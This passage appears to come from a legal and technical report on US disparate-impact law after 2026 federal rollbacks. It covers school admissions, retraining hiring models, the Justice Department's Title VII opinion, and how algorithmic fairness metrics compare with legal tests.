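In the previous five years, Asian American students had received between 65% and 75% of the offers. Under the new policy they received 56 fewer offers than the year before, although the class had grown by 64 places. But offers to low-income Asian American students rose from one to 51.

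A parents' group sued under the Equal Protection Clause. The trial judge ruled for the parents in 2022, but the Fourth Circuit reversed two to one. Judge King first held that the policy had no disparate impact on Asian American students, because they still had the highest success rate of any group. He declined to compare their results before and after the change because he thought doing so would turn the old policy's results into a permanent quota.

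King also found no discriminatory purpose. *Feeney* requires more than foresight, so it would not be enough that the board hoped to admit more Black and Hispanic students and could foresee that other groups' shares would fall. The board had ordered staff to use only race-neutral methods and not to seek any particular racial mix. It had also voted down the one plan for which the superintendent had projected racial results. Judge Heytens added that courts had spent decades telling schools to try race-neutral methods first, and that treating those methods as suspect would be a "judicial bait-and-switch". Judge Rushing dissented, citing the racial data the board had requested and its members' private messages as evidence that the board had set out to change the school's racial composition in exactly the way it did.

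The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2024, which does not mean it agreed with the result. Alito (2024), joined by Justice Thomas, dissented from the refusal in *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board*. He wrote that under the Fourth Circuit's reasoning, intentional discrimination is constitutional "so long as it is not too severe". He imagined a high school where 15% of students are Black but 10 of the 12 basketball players are. The principal tells the coach that the team has too many Black players, and the coach removes five of them under a neutral-looking rule. Black students would still make up about 42% of the team, so under the Fourth Circuit's approach they would have suffered no disparate impact.

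Alito's example is a strong objection to the Fourth Circuit's way of measuring harm. The court's reasoning also resembles the defence based on good overall results that the Supreme Court rejected under Title VII in *Teal*. But the emails in the example make the principal's purpose clear, whereas the Fairfax board's purpose was in dispute. A court could count the fall in offers as harm and still decide that the board had not acted because of it.

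The Supreme Court could resolve the dispute over harm in the Montgomery County case, where the Fourth Circuit relied on its Fairfax ruling, ABC News reports. The Supreme Court had turned away two similar cases in three years before accepting this one, according to Law360's *Supreme Court To Tackle Admissions Bias Circuit Split*. If it rules that challengers need not show disproportionate harm, the officials' purpose would matter more, but the ruling might not settle which purposes are unlawful.

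### Widening access and altering racial balance

In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel wrote that even a neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance, and that the victims are the members of the group whose share falls. It cited Alito's dissent, which is not binding law, and a 2026 Supreme Court decision on voting districts.

Justice Scalia had made a similar argument in his *Ricci* concurrence, writing that an employer who avoided a quota but designed its hiring practices to achieve the same end would "surely" be guilty of discrimination. Yet he joined Kennedy's opinion in full, including the passage on test design. His argument is compatible with that passage if providing a "fair opportunity" means removing obstacles that the job does not justify, rather than designing the test to reach a desired percentage.

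The hard cases fall between those two aims. Suppose an employer has two tests that predict performance equally well, and it chooses the one with the smaller racial disparity because it wants more Black managers. Read literally, the Justice Department's position would make that choice intentional discrimination. But Title VII can make an employer liable for refusing such an alternative, and the Office of Legal Counsel accepts that a refusal may be evidence of discrimination. The law can hardly make an employer liable whether it adopts the test or refuses it. *Ricci* is also hard to reconcile with a ban on considering race at all when designing a test. New Haven's consultants had sought out minority firefighters when they studied the jobs, and Kennedy counted the city's care in doing this in its favour.

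Heytens's view therefore has more support in precedent, at least where officials set no racial target and the new criteria serve an independent purpose. An employer that keeps changing its criteria until the projected hires are 30% Black is in a much weaker position. Its records would make it easy to argue that it chose the final criteria because of the people they excluded as well as those they let in.

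### Is retraining a model more like designing a test or discarding one?

*Ricci* concerned an exam that New Haven gave once, on known dates. An employer can retrain a hiring model at any time, so whether it may do so to reduce a disparity depends on whose results the new version changes.

If the employer has not yet used the model, retraining it closely resembles test design. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* gives the example of a résumé-screening tool that Amazon built but did not use. In 2015 the company discovered that the tool penalised women's résumés. Developers can find such a problem by running a model on old records. Nobody in those records is waiting for a decision, so correcting the model at that stage takes no place away from anyone. However, a correction that scores people differently by sex could still be disparate treatment.

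Retraining in the middle of a hiring round is closer to what New Haven did. Suppose the employer in the worked example scores its 1,000 applicants, sees selection rates of 40% and 20%, and retrains the model because of the gap. The new model also selects 320 people, 216 from group A and 104 from group B. At least 24 members of group A who were selected the first time are now rejected. They could argue that the employer discarded their results because of race. The employer could answer that they had not spent months studying or even seen their scores, so they had less reason than the firefighters to rely on the outcome. That difference is real but may not be enough, because Kennedy began with the reason for the city's decision, and Title VII does not require a plaintiff to have relied on a result.

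The employer would then need a strong basis in evidence, which the gap of 20 percentage points would not provide. Proof that the scores do not predict performance might be enough, and so might a tested alternative that works equally well and has less disparate impact. The employer would have a stronger legal position if it had found an ordinary fault, such as software that misread every résumé in a certain file format. It could discard those scores because they were wrong, whatever the race of the people who benefited, provided it would have done the same had the fault favoured another group.

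Retraining between hiring rounds follows the course that Hornick recommended to New Haven, which was to honour the existing results and change the process for future applicants. Under *Ricci*, this should normally count as advance design. Leaving the model alone also has risks, since *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* notes that an employer that knows its algorithm is biased will find it harder to deny that it had an alternative. However, if the employer retrains the model, a rejected applicant's lawyer could ask for the old version, run it on the new applicants and list everyone it would have selected. The list would not prove that the employer retrained the model for an unlawful reason, but it would give the lawsuit named people who lost places. An employer that redesigns a paper exam in advance avoids this problem, because nobody can say exactly who would have passed an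 exam that was never given.

Some systems produce results continuously instead of in separate rounds. After the Justice Department sued Meta in 2022 over how its software distributed housing advertisements by race, the company agreed to add a second algorithm that rebalances the results. The comparison with the firefighters in *Ricci* is weak here, because people who see advertisements have not earned a place in the audience. An employer that accepts applications every day is closer to *Ricci*, because each new version of its model may reverse the outcome for someone who has already applied. The employer can avoid this by scoring each applicant with the version in use on the day they applied and using a retrained model only for later applicants.

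## Whether disparate-impact liability is constitutional and who still enforces it

In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court interpreted Title VII and left open whether the Constitution allows disparate-impact liability. The argument that the Constitution forbids it began in one justice's concurring opinion and is now federal policy. Several agencies have stopped enforcing disparate-impact rules, and the Justice Department considers the EEOC's version of the test unconstitutional. Congress has not changed the statutes, and private plaintiffs can still sue under them.

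### Scalia's concurrence

Justice Scalia argued in *Ricci* that the Constitution forbids the federal government from discriminating by race and from passing laws that make others do so. In his view, disparate-impact law puts "a racial thumb on the scales" because it often requires employers to look at the racial outcomes of their policies and base decisions on those outcomes.

He considered whether the law might be upheld if disparate impact is only an evidentiary tool that helps courts "smoke out" intentional discrimination. But he doubted that Title VII fits this description, because good faith alone does not give an employer a defence.

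Scalia's argument is most persuasive when an employer cannot cheaply find out whether a practice is lawful. Suppose a firm's aptitude test passes 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants. The firm could pay for a validation study and still lose in court, or it could quietly hire by race until its hiring rates match. Hiring by race this way is illegal, but the white applicants who lose places may never learn of it. The argument is weaker when the firm can drop a requirement that serves no purpose, because that removes an obstacle for applicants of every race.

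### The voting cases of 2026

The Supreme Court took up a similar conflict in voting law. Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act forbids states from using voting practices that result in denying or limiting the right to vote because of race. Since the 1980s, courts had used it to make some states draw more districts in which a minority group forms the majority. In 2022, Louisiana adopted a congressional map in which one of six districts was majority-Black. A federal judge found that the map probably violated section 2. The state then drew a second majority-Black district, which stretched about 250 miles from Shreveport to Baton Rouge, and voters sued because the state had used race to draw it.

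In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), six Supreme Court justices ruled against the new map. Justice Alito accepted that a state may use race where section 2 requires it, but he read section 2 so narrowly that it had never required the second district. A state now violates it only if the circumstances support a "strong inference" of intentional discrimination. Challengers usually offer an alternative map to show what the state could have done. They may no longer use race to draw that map, and it must achieve all the state's lawful aims, including partisan ones, as well as the state's own map does. The Court noted that computers can generate millions of maps, so a challenger can easily find a suitable one if it exists.

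Louisiana lost even though the Court agreed that the state had reasonably expected the judge to impose a second majority-Black district. That result should worry public employers that rely on the defence in *Ricci*. If the Supreme Court later narrows liability under Title VII, a city that relied on the established test may be left without a valid defence.

On June 2, 2026, the Supreme Court let Alabama use a map with one majority-Black district in that year's elections. Its unsigned order in *Allen v. Milligan* described *Callais* as resolving a tension between vote-dilution claims and "our colorblind Constitution". The challengers' map failed because it was worse than the state's at keeping a Gulf Coast community together and at keeping incumbents out of each other's districts. Justice Sotomayor, writing for three dissenters, objected that the trial court had found intentional discrimination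 after hearing 51 witnesses. The majority thought the trial court should have presumed that the legislators acted in good faith. The order was an interim ruling about who would probably win, but it suggests that the new test will be hard to meet even with evidence of intent.

Neither case concerned employment, and part of the reasoning in *Callais* does not carry over to it. Congress passed section 2 to enforce the Fifteenth Amendment, which forbids only intentional racial discrimination in voting, and the Court held that Congress cannot enforce a right by changing what the right is. For private employers, Title VII rests on the commerce power, which has no such limit. The reasoning has more force in suits for damages against state governments, where Congress relied on the Fourteenth Amendment. Title VII's wording also differs, since section 703(k) expressly makes employers liable for an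 unjustified disparate impact. But the Court's concern about laws that push people to use race could also apply to Title VII.

### The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion

Andrea Lucas, who chairs the EEOC, asked the Justice Department in February 2026 whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions are constitutional as the EEOC applies them. On June 9, the department's Office of Legal Counsel answered that they are not. It quoted the sentence about the colourblind Constitution from *Allen*, but used brackets to replace "vote-dilution" with "[disparate-impact]" and the Voting Rights Act with "[Title VII]". The Supreme Court has never made that statement about Title VII.

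The Office starts from the premise that nearly every job requirement or hiring process has a disparate impact on some protected group. On that premise, almost any employer could be sued, and the safest response would be to balance its workforce across those groups. The government would then be indirectly causing racial discrimination that it may not practise itself.

The Office concludes that disparate-impact liability can survive as the evidentiary tool that Scalia had described. It relies on a rule of interpretation: lawyers generally prefer a reading of a statute that avoids constitutional problems, if the words allow one. The Office places three limits on claims and treats all of them as essential.

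**The Office would make business necessity easier to prove.** Under the established test, an employer can prove it by showing, for example, that a practice predicts who will perform well (National Women's Law Center, 2026). The Office would instead presume that ordinary requirements are job related, and would accept any practice that is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose. It cites older decisions in which "necessary" meant little more than useful, and Justice Kennedy's statement in *Inclusive Communities* that defendants need leeway to explain their policies.

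This departs greatly from the established test. Congress put the burden of proof on employers in 1991, and a presumption in their favour removes most of that burden. The Office's standard for employers is even lower than the one in *Wards Cove*.

The Office's list of presumptively job-related requirements includes aptitude tests and high school diplomas, both of which Duke Power required in *Griggs*. The company's belief that they would improve its workforce might well have satisfied the Office's standard. The Office suggests that *Griggs* involved a serious risk of intentional discrimination, given the company's history of segregation and when it introduced the tests. That is historically plausible, but the Supreme Court accepted the finding that Duke Power had no discriminatory purpose and still ruled against the company.

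**Robust causation.** The established test already requires the plaintiff to show that a particular practice caused the disparity, so the Office changes less here. It stresses that plaintiffs must allege facts showing causation when they file the case, before they can demand the employer's records. A rejected applicant seldom knows a hiring model's selection rates, let alone why they differ between groups. The Office also excludes disparities caused by "external factors".

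The worked example from the first section shows how much could depend on those external factors. The model selected 40% of group A and 20% of group B, but 50% of the applicants in group A would have done the job well, compared with 30% in group B. In group A, the model selected 60% of the people who would have done well and 20% of the others. At those rates, it would have selected this many people from group B:

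0.60 × 120 + 0.20 × 280 = 72 + 56 = 128, or 32% of the group

The difference in the applicants' ability therefore accounts for 8 of the 20 percentage points, and the model's errors for the other 12. Under the established test, the plaintiff can generally rely on the whole gap. On a strict reading of the Office's test, the plaintiff would have to separate the 12 points from the 8, which is impossible without knowing how the rejected applicants would have performed.

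**An equally effective alternative.** The Office requires the plaintiff to prove that another practice would have less disparate impact and work equally well, taking account of its cost. If the cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable", the employer wins. The 1991 Act left open whether the alternative must be equally effective. Those words do not appear in Section 703(k), and the Office adds them in brackets when it quotes the statute.

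The Office finds some support in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), where the Supreme Court treated the existence of a less harmful test as evidence that the employer's own test was a pretext. But experts can nearly always dispute a comparison of two selection methods. An applicant might produce a model that matches the employer's accuracy on past records with half the disparity, and still lose because the employer could reasonably argue that the applicant's model would cost more to maintain.

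These limits would apply to sex, religion and national origin as well as race, because section 703(k) covers them all in the same words. But most of the Office's constitutional argument is about race, and the Constitution gives governments somewhat more freedom to classify people by sex. The Office did not apply its conclusions to the age discrimination act, because age classifications do not raise the same constitutional problem. It also argued, relying on *Ames*, that members of majority groups can bring disparate-impact claims on the same terms as everyone else.

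### The validation and affirmative-action regulations

The Office also found two sets of EEOC regulations unlawful. It counted 34 items that the Uniform Guidelines' validation rules require an employer to document for a criterion-related study, 25 for a construct study and 19 for a content study. It objected that employers must also investigate which part of their process caused the disparity, although Title VII puts that burden on the plaintiff.

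The complaint about paperwork is reasonable, especially for small firms, but the EEOC could shorten the list without lowering the standard of proof in section 703(k). Validation can also reduce the pressure that worries the Office, because an employer with good evidence for its test has less reason to balance the results by race.

The 1979 affirmative-action regulations allow an employer to adopt race-conscious goals and timetables after a "reasonable self analysis" finds an actual or potential adverse impact. The employer does not need to show that it broke the law, and may act even if it would have had an arguable defence. The Office's argument is stronger here, because the regulations require much less evidence than *Ricci* does.

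*Weber* and *Johnson* still bind the lower courts, and the Office did not claim otherwise, although it gave reasons to doubt them. Title VII protects employers that rely in good faith on the EEOC's written interpretations, but if the agency withdraws these regulations, employers with voluntary plans will lose that protection for later decisions.

### Kim and Johnson's reply

The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson answered the Office in an essay whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). They argue that the express words of Title VII and decades of Supreme Court decisions support disparate-impact liability, and that it has never required racial proportionality. They also argue that Congress had the power to enact it under both the Commerce Clause and the Fourteenth Amendment. They object that the Office gives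 no evidence for its claim that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate.

The statute's text favours Kim and Johnson. The 1991 Act made unjustified disparate impact unlawful in its own right and allowed compensatory and punitive damages only for intentional discrimination. That distinction makes little sense if a disparate-impact claim is only a way to prove intent. The Office can argue that constitutional doubts justify a less natural reading, but that reading must still be "fairly possible". The clause requires employers to "demonstrate" that their practices are job related, so it is hard to read as creating a presumption in their favour.

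Precedent is less one-sided. Kennedy wrote in *Inclusive Communities* that disparate-impact liability "has always been properly limited", which suggests he thought the existing test was constitutional. But he also warned that, without adequate safeguards, such liability might cause people to use race pervasively. Only two of the five justices in his majority were still on the Court when it decided *Callais*, and both dissented. Lower courts must follow the older decisions, but the current Supreme Court might not.

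Some public bodies have used race-based means to respond to disparities. New Haven discarded its exam results, and state employment offices ranked job seekers within their racial groups. These cases support the Office's claim that the pressure exists, but they don't show how common such responses are or what private employers do. The law also stopped both practices. *Teal* further weakens the incentive, because an employer that balances its final numbers can still be liable for disparities at an earlier stage. Some incentive remains, however, because an employer could avoid a claim by balancing every stage.

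The Office would need to compare how employers at risk of a lawsuit behave with how other employers behave to establish that disparate-impact liability generally compels discrimination. Instead, it relies mainly on judicial opinions and legal scholarship. Kim and Johnson are therefore right that the factual claim is unproven, though a court might accept the argument about incentives without proof.

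If the Supreme Court takes up the question, the consequences will depend heavily on the grounds for its decision. If it only reads section 703(k) more narrowly, Congress can amend the statute and states can keep broader laws. If it holds that disparate-impact liability violates equal protection, state laws imposing it would be unconstitutional too. Banks and Wu (2026), in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, warn that a colourblind reading of equal protection could threaten laws that respond to group disparities in AI systems.

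### What the federal agencies have withdrawn

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 in April 2025. It set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability as far as possible in every field, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). Some agencies have since repealed disparate-impact regulations, and others have stopped bringing disparate-impact cases.

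The EEOC stopped investigating disparate-impact complaints, and in June 2026 it adopted an enforcement plan that prioritizes disparate treatment, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democratic appointee, objected that employers increasingly use AI tools that can contain biases. Her objection is serious because many of those biases are unintentional, and a disparate-treatment claim may not cover them.

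In October the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance for employers that screen applicants for criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). On December 8, it voted two to one to rescind the selection standards in the Uniform Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* (2026). Its regulatory agenda had projected that the change would take effect in January 2027. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC also said the change would not affect how other agencies interpret the Guidelines.

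On the same day, the commissioners voted two to one to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex by job category each year. The EEOC had collected this data since 1966 and used it to look for signs of discrimination, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The EEOC (2026) had published the proposal in July and held a hearing in August. Morenoff (2026), who supports the Office of Legal Counsel's position, also opposes the reports. The reports cover a company's workers but not its rejected applicants, so they could never be used to calculate a hiring model's selection rates. Ending them will mainly make it harder for the agency to identify companies worth investigating.

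Outside employment, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded in another opinion, dated June 12, that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act creates no disparate-impact liability. De Kervor and Levine call the two June opinions a coordinated assault, and note that a third opinion found federal programmes for "socially disadvantaged" farmers unconstitutional. In August the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, also gave up disparate-impact cases. It argued that they exceed its authority and effectively require companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

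| Date | Step | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Executive Order 14281 tells agencies to abandon disparate impact | Binds federal agencies, not courts or states |
| December 2025 | Justice Department repeals parts of its Title VI rule | Ends that department's effects rule; private suits over effects were already unavailable |
| January 2026 | HUD proposes removing its disparate-impact regulations | None as a proposal; *Inclusive Communities* still binds courts |
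| April 22, 2026 | CFPB publishes its rule removing the effects test, effective July 21 | Changes the regulation; courts decide what the Act means |
| June 9, 2026 | Office of Legal Counsel issues its Title VII opinion | Guides the executive branch only |
| June and July 2026 | Transportation and Education Departments rescind their Title VI effects rules | Ends those departments' rules |
| August 2026 | FTC gives up disparate-impact cases | Affects only the FTC's own enforcement |
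| September 2026 | Fourteen attorneys general publish joint guidance | Explains existing law and creates no new rights |
| October 29, 2026 | National Urban League and a community developers' association sue over the CFPB rule | A court could set the rule aside |
| December 8, 2026 | EEOC votes to rescind the Guidelines' selection standards and end demographic reports | Changes the EEOC's rules, not section 703(k) |

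### What still binds the courts

Courts hearing disparate-impact cases must apply the statute and Supreme Court precedent. Jackson Walker's *Disparate Impact Under Fire* explains that they owe no deference to an Office of Legal Counsel opinion, which is advice to the executive branch. The Justice Department nevertheless announced that businesses could use aptitude tests, SAT scores and criminal-background checks without fear of violating Title VII merely because groups get different results. Relying on that announcement is risky for employers, because private plaintiffs can still ask a court to apply the established test.

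Formal regulations have more weight than legal opinions, but they do not settle a statute's meaning either. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts have interpreted statutes for themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. A court could therefore find that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers discriminatory effects even though the CFPB now denies it. A borrower who sued might still lose, because the Act protects lenders that comply in good faith with the CFPB's rules.

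Workers must complain to the EEOC before they can sue under Title VII. If the agency closes a complaint without investigating, it sends the worker a notice of the right to sue, and the worker then has 90 days to go to court. The worker has to find a lawyer and a statistician without the government's help. This is a serious obstacle for a single applicant whom a model has rejected, but less so for a class action with thousands of members. Employers can defend themselves with the Office's arguments, and Crowell & Moring expects them to, so a private suit could bring the constitutional question to the Supreme Court.

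States are the other main enforcers. *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, from the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states, says that neither the President nor federal agencies can rewrite laws that Congress passed. That is correct for Title VII, where disparate-impact liability is in the statute, but it is less reassuring for Title VI, where protection against discriminatory effects came from the agencies' own regulations. The attorneys general, including those of California, New York and Illinois, can also bring cases under state civil rights laws. A company that uses one hiring model nationwide may therefore have to justify its selection rates to a state court even if no federal agency asks about them.

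## What outcome-based fairness definitions measure and which legal test each resembles

Computer scientists have proposed many measures of fairness. *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness* (Lam, 2024) cites a count of nearly two dozen, none of which fully matches a legal definition of discrimination. The best-known measures compare two groups on a single rate, such as the share of job applicants selected or the share of capable applicants rejected.

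### Four definitions applied to the hiring example

In the formulas below, G is an applicant's group, D = 1 means the employer selects the applicant, and Y = 1 means the applicant would do the job well. P(D = 1 | G = A) is the probability of selection for an applicant in group A.

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires equal selection rates:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

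The hiring model selects 40% of group A and 20% of group B, so it fails.

Equal opportunity compares only the people who would do the job well. It requires equal true-positive rates (TPR), meaning that the employer selects the same share of capable applicants from each group:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

The employer selects 180 of the 300 capable applicants in group A (60%) and 60 of the 120 in group B (50%), so the model fails this test too. To match group A's rate, the employer would have to select 12 more capable applicants from group B.

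Equalised odds adds the condition that false-positive rates (FPR) are equal. The FPR is the share of unsuitable applicants whom the employer selects by mistake:

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

The employer selects 60 of the 300 unsuitable applicants in group A (20%) and 20 of the 280 in group B (7.1%). In hiring, a false positive benefits the applicant, so this gap also favours group A.

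Predictive parity concerns only the people the employer selected. It requires the same positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of them who turn out to do the job well:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

That share is 180 of 240 in group A and 60 of 80 in group B, or 75% in both. The model satisfies predictive parity and fails the other three definitions.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equal opportunity and equalised odds because they considered demographic parity seriously flawed. An employer can satisfy parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. If this employer gave 48 extra places to people drawn at random from those it had rejected in group B, only about nine of them would do the job well. Parity also rules out a perfect model whenever one group has a larger share of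 capable applicants. A model that made no mistakes would select 50% of group A and 30% of group B, giving an impact ratio of 0.60. This is below the four-fifths threshold, even though no employer could have better evidence that its model predicts performance.

Equal opportunity and equalised odds, the definitions that replaced demographic parity, have a similar weakness, because a selection method unrelated to the job can satisfy them. A lottery that selected 32% of all applicants would, on average, select 32% of the capable people and 32% of the unsuitable people in each group, so it would satisfy all three definitions. It would fail predictive parity, because 50% of the winners from group A but only 30% of those from group B would do the job well.

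### Calibration

Calibration concerns the model's scores, before the employer applies a threshold. A score S is calibrated across groups if people with the same score are equally likely to do the job well, whichever group they belong to:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B), for every score s

Unlike calibration, predictive parity averages over everyone above the threshold, so a calibrated score can fail it, as Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. Suppose every selected applicant scored either 0.9 or 0.6. In both groups, 90% of the people who scored 0.9 do the job well, as do 60% of those who scored 0.6. If half of the people selected from each group scored 0.9, then 75% of those selected from each group would do well, as in the hiring example. But if only 20 of the 80 people selected from group B scored 0.9 and the other 60 scored 0.6,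 then 18 + 36 = 54 of them would do well, or 67.5%. The score would still be calibrated in both groups, but the model would no longer satisfy predictive parity.

### Why the definitions conflict

Three of these rates determine the fourth. Let p be the base rate, which is the share of a group's applicants who would do the job well. Chouldechova shows that:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

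The formula follows from counting people. Multiplying TPR by p gives the capable people selected, as a share of the group. Multiplying that by (1 − PPV) / PPV gives the unsuitable people selected alongside them. Dividing by 1 − p turns that figure into a share of all the unsuitable people in the group. In the hiring example, the base rates are 50% and 30%:

group A: FPR = 0.50 / 0.50 × 0.25 / 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.20

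group B: FPR = 0.30 / 0.70 × 0.25 / 0.75 × 0.50 ≈ 0.071

If the employer improves its model until it also finds 60% of the capable people in group B, while keeping the PPV at 75%, group B's FPR rises to 8.6%, but group A's is still 20%. Whenever the two groups have the same PPV and TPR, group B's FPR will be three sevenths of group A's, because the ratio of capable to unsuitable people, p / (1 − p), is 1 in group A and 3/7 in group B. If the employer instead gives group B the same error rates as group A, it selects 72 capable and 56 unsuitable people from group B, and the PPV there drops to 56%. A useful model can satisfy both predictive parity and equalised odds only if the groups have equal base rates, or if it selects no unsuitable people and misses the same share of capable people in each group.

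This conflict explains a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company that made the tool, replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova examined data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both claims were right. In these data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool that satisfied predictive parity had to have unequal error rates.

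Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Except in special cases, a calibrated score cannot have the same average in both groups for capable people and also for unsuitable people.

Better software cannot remove the conflict, but the base rates in the formula may be wrong. In an earlier example, men and women did equally good work, but biased supervisors gave good ratings to 60% of the men and 40% of the women. A model that predicted those ratings perfectly would select 600 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women. It would satisfy equal opportunity, equalised odds and predictive parity, because all three are calculated as if the ratings were accurate. Only the selection rates would differ. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring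 Fairness*, count this as an advantage of comparing selection rates, although they criticise relying on such comparisons alone.

### What a target means in places

When the number of places is fixed, a target for selection rates is also a target for the number of people selected from each group. The employer in the example has 320 places.

| Target | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio | Places moved to group B |
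|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (original model) | 240 (40%) | 80 (20%) | 0.50 | 0 |
| Four fifths | 208 (34.7%) | 112 (28%) | 0.81 | 32 |
| Demographic parity | 192 (32%) | 128 (32%) | 1.00 | 48 |

Group B can have anywhere from 112 to 145 places under the four-fifths target. Above 145, group A's selection rate would fall below four fifths of group B's. If the places are only interviews, the employer might add more instead of moving any between groups. It could meet the target with 48 extra interviews by keeping all 240 people from group A and interviewing 128 from group B.

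An equal-opportunity target does not fix each group's share of the places in this way, because the number selected from each group also depends on how many of its applicants are capable and how many mistakes the model makes.

### When a target works as a quota

If the employer tells its software to choose the best 320 people subject to taking 128 from group B, it has set a quota, even if the programmer calls it a fairness constraint. The software would fill 128 places from group B alone, and the 48 people from group A would lose their places as a result. This would be so even though the employer could argue that its figure depends on who applied, unlike the 16 places that the medical school reserved in *Bakke*. Exact parity also doesn't look like the result of an unbiased process, since a fair lottery among the same 1,000 applicants would give group B exactly 128 places only about one time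 in 18.

An employer can also use the same figures only as a reason to investigate. If it sees rates of 40% and 20%, it might discover that the model penalises something irrelevant to the work, remove that feature before the next hiring round and accept whatever rates result. It might instead find that the model measures a skill the job requires, and leave the model unchanged.

Many systems fall between these two cases. A developer might choose a model because its selection rates meet the four-fifths rule on old records, then apply it to new applicants with one threshold and no information about their group. This is not strictly a quota, because the new applicants may differ from the old ones and nobody is guaranteed a place. But the developer still chose the model for its effect on racial shares, and the Justice Department regards that as intentional discrimination.

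Raghavan and Kim describe a similar shift in how these tests are used. Courts apply them to past outcomes for real applicants to decide whether a practice needs justifying, while developers treat them as a goal for the model to meet. This gives developers a reason to pass the test without making the model fairer. For example, a company can add well-qualified members of the disadvantaged group to its test data, which raises the group's measured selection rate but changes nothing for real applicants. Even without such manipulation, a result applies only to the data used in the test, so a model that reaches parity in New York may not do so in Atlanta.

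The Office of Legal Counsel says the EEOC's guidelines function as a "qualified racial-proportionality mandate", as Knappenberger (2026) reports in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*. That description fits a developer's fixed requirement that the impact ratio be at least four fifths (0.80) better than it fits the guidelines, which let an employer keep a properly validated test with a lower ratio.

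### How the 80% ratio came to stand for disparate impact

Computer scientists helped turn the 80% threshold from a warning sign into a rule. In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) defined a data set as having disparate impact if the minority's selection rate was no more than 80% of the majority's. They noted that business necessity can excuse a disparity and that the Supreme Court had resisted a rigid formula, but they still described the ratio as "the legal definition we base our work on".

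Feldman and colleagues' main idea was to detect a disparity by trying to guess people's group from their outcomes. In the hiring example, suppose we guess that every selected applicant belongs to group A and every rejected applicant to group B. The guess would be wrong for 60% of group A and 20% of group B, an average error of 40%. If the impact ratio were 0.80 and group B's selection rate were still 20%, group A's rate would be 25% and the average error would be 47.5%. An error below 47.5% therefore means the ratio is below 0.80. Feldman and colleagues extended this to the features a model uses. If nobody can guess people's group accurately enough from those features, no model that relies on them can produce a ratio below 0.80. They presented it as a strength that the method doesn't judge the algorithm itself, but in court that would be a serious gap, because the employer's defence depends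 on what the algorithm measures and why.

*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) objects that "disparate impact" now has three meanings: a body of law, a court's finding that someone broke that law, and a number. It also shows that the number differs from the federal rule of thumb. The Guidelines compare each group's selection rate with the highest rate of any group, whereas Feldman and colleagues compare it with the majority's rate. Suppose an employer selects 50% of Asian applicants, 38% of white applicants (the majority) and 31% of Black applicants. The ratio for Black applicants is 0.82 under Feldman and colleagues' definition and 0.62 under the Guidelines.

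Watkins and colleagues found the ratio in popular fairness software, so developers may keep using it even if the Guidelines disappear. *Ensuring Fairness with Transparent Auditing of Quantitative Bias in AI Systems* (2024) still gives the ratio as the formula for disparate impact. Courts have been more cautious about the four-fifths rule. Raghavan and Kim quote *Watson*, where the Supreme Court remarked that the rule had not provided "more than a rule of thumb for the courts". They also cite *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), in which a federal appeals court refused to treat a ratio above four fifths as decisive.

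### The nearest legal tests

| Definition | Rates in the example (A, B) | Nearest legal idea | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 40%, 20% | The first step of a disparate-impact claim | A court goes on to consider justification and alternatives |
| Equal opportunity | 60%, 50% | The comparison of qualified people in *Wards Cove* | Courts identify qualified people by visible requirements, not future performance |
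| Equalised odds | TPR 60%, 50%; FPR 20%, 7.1% | No settled counterpart | Courts do not require equal error rates |
| Predictive parity | 75%, 75% | Evidence that a test is valid | A test can predict equally badly for both groups |
| Calibration | Unknown without the scores | Evidence that a test is valid | A calibrated score can still ignore relevant information |

Demographic parity has the clearest legal counterpart, but even at the first step of a claim it leaves out causation and statistical significance.

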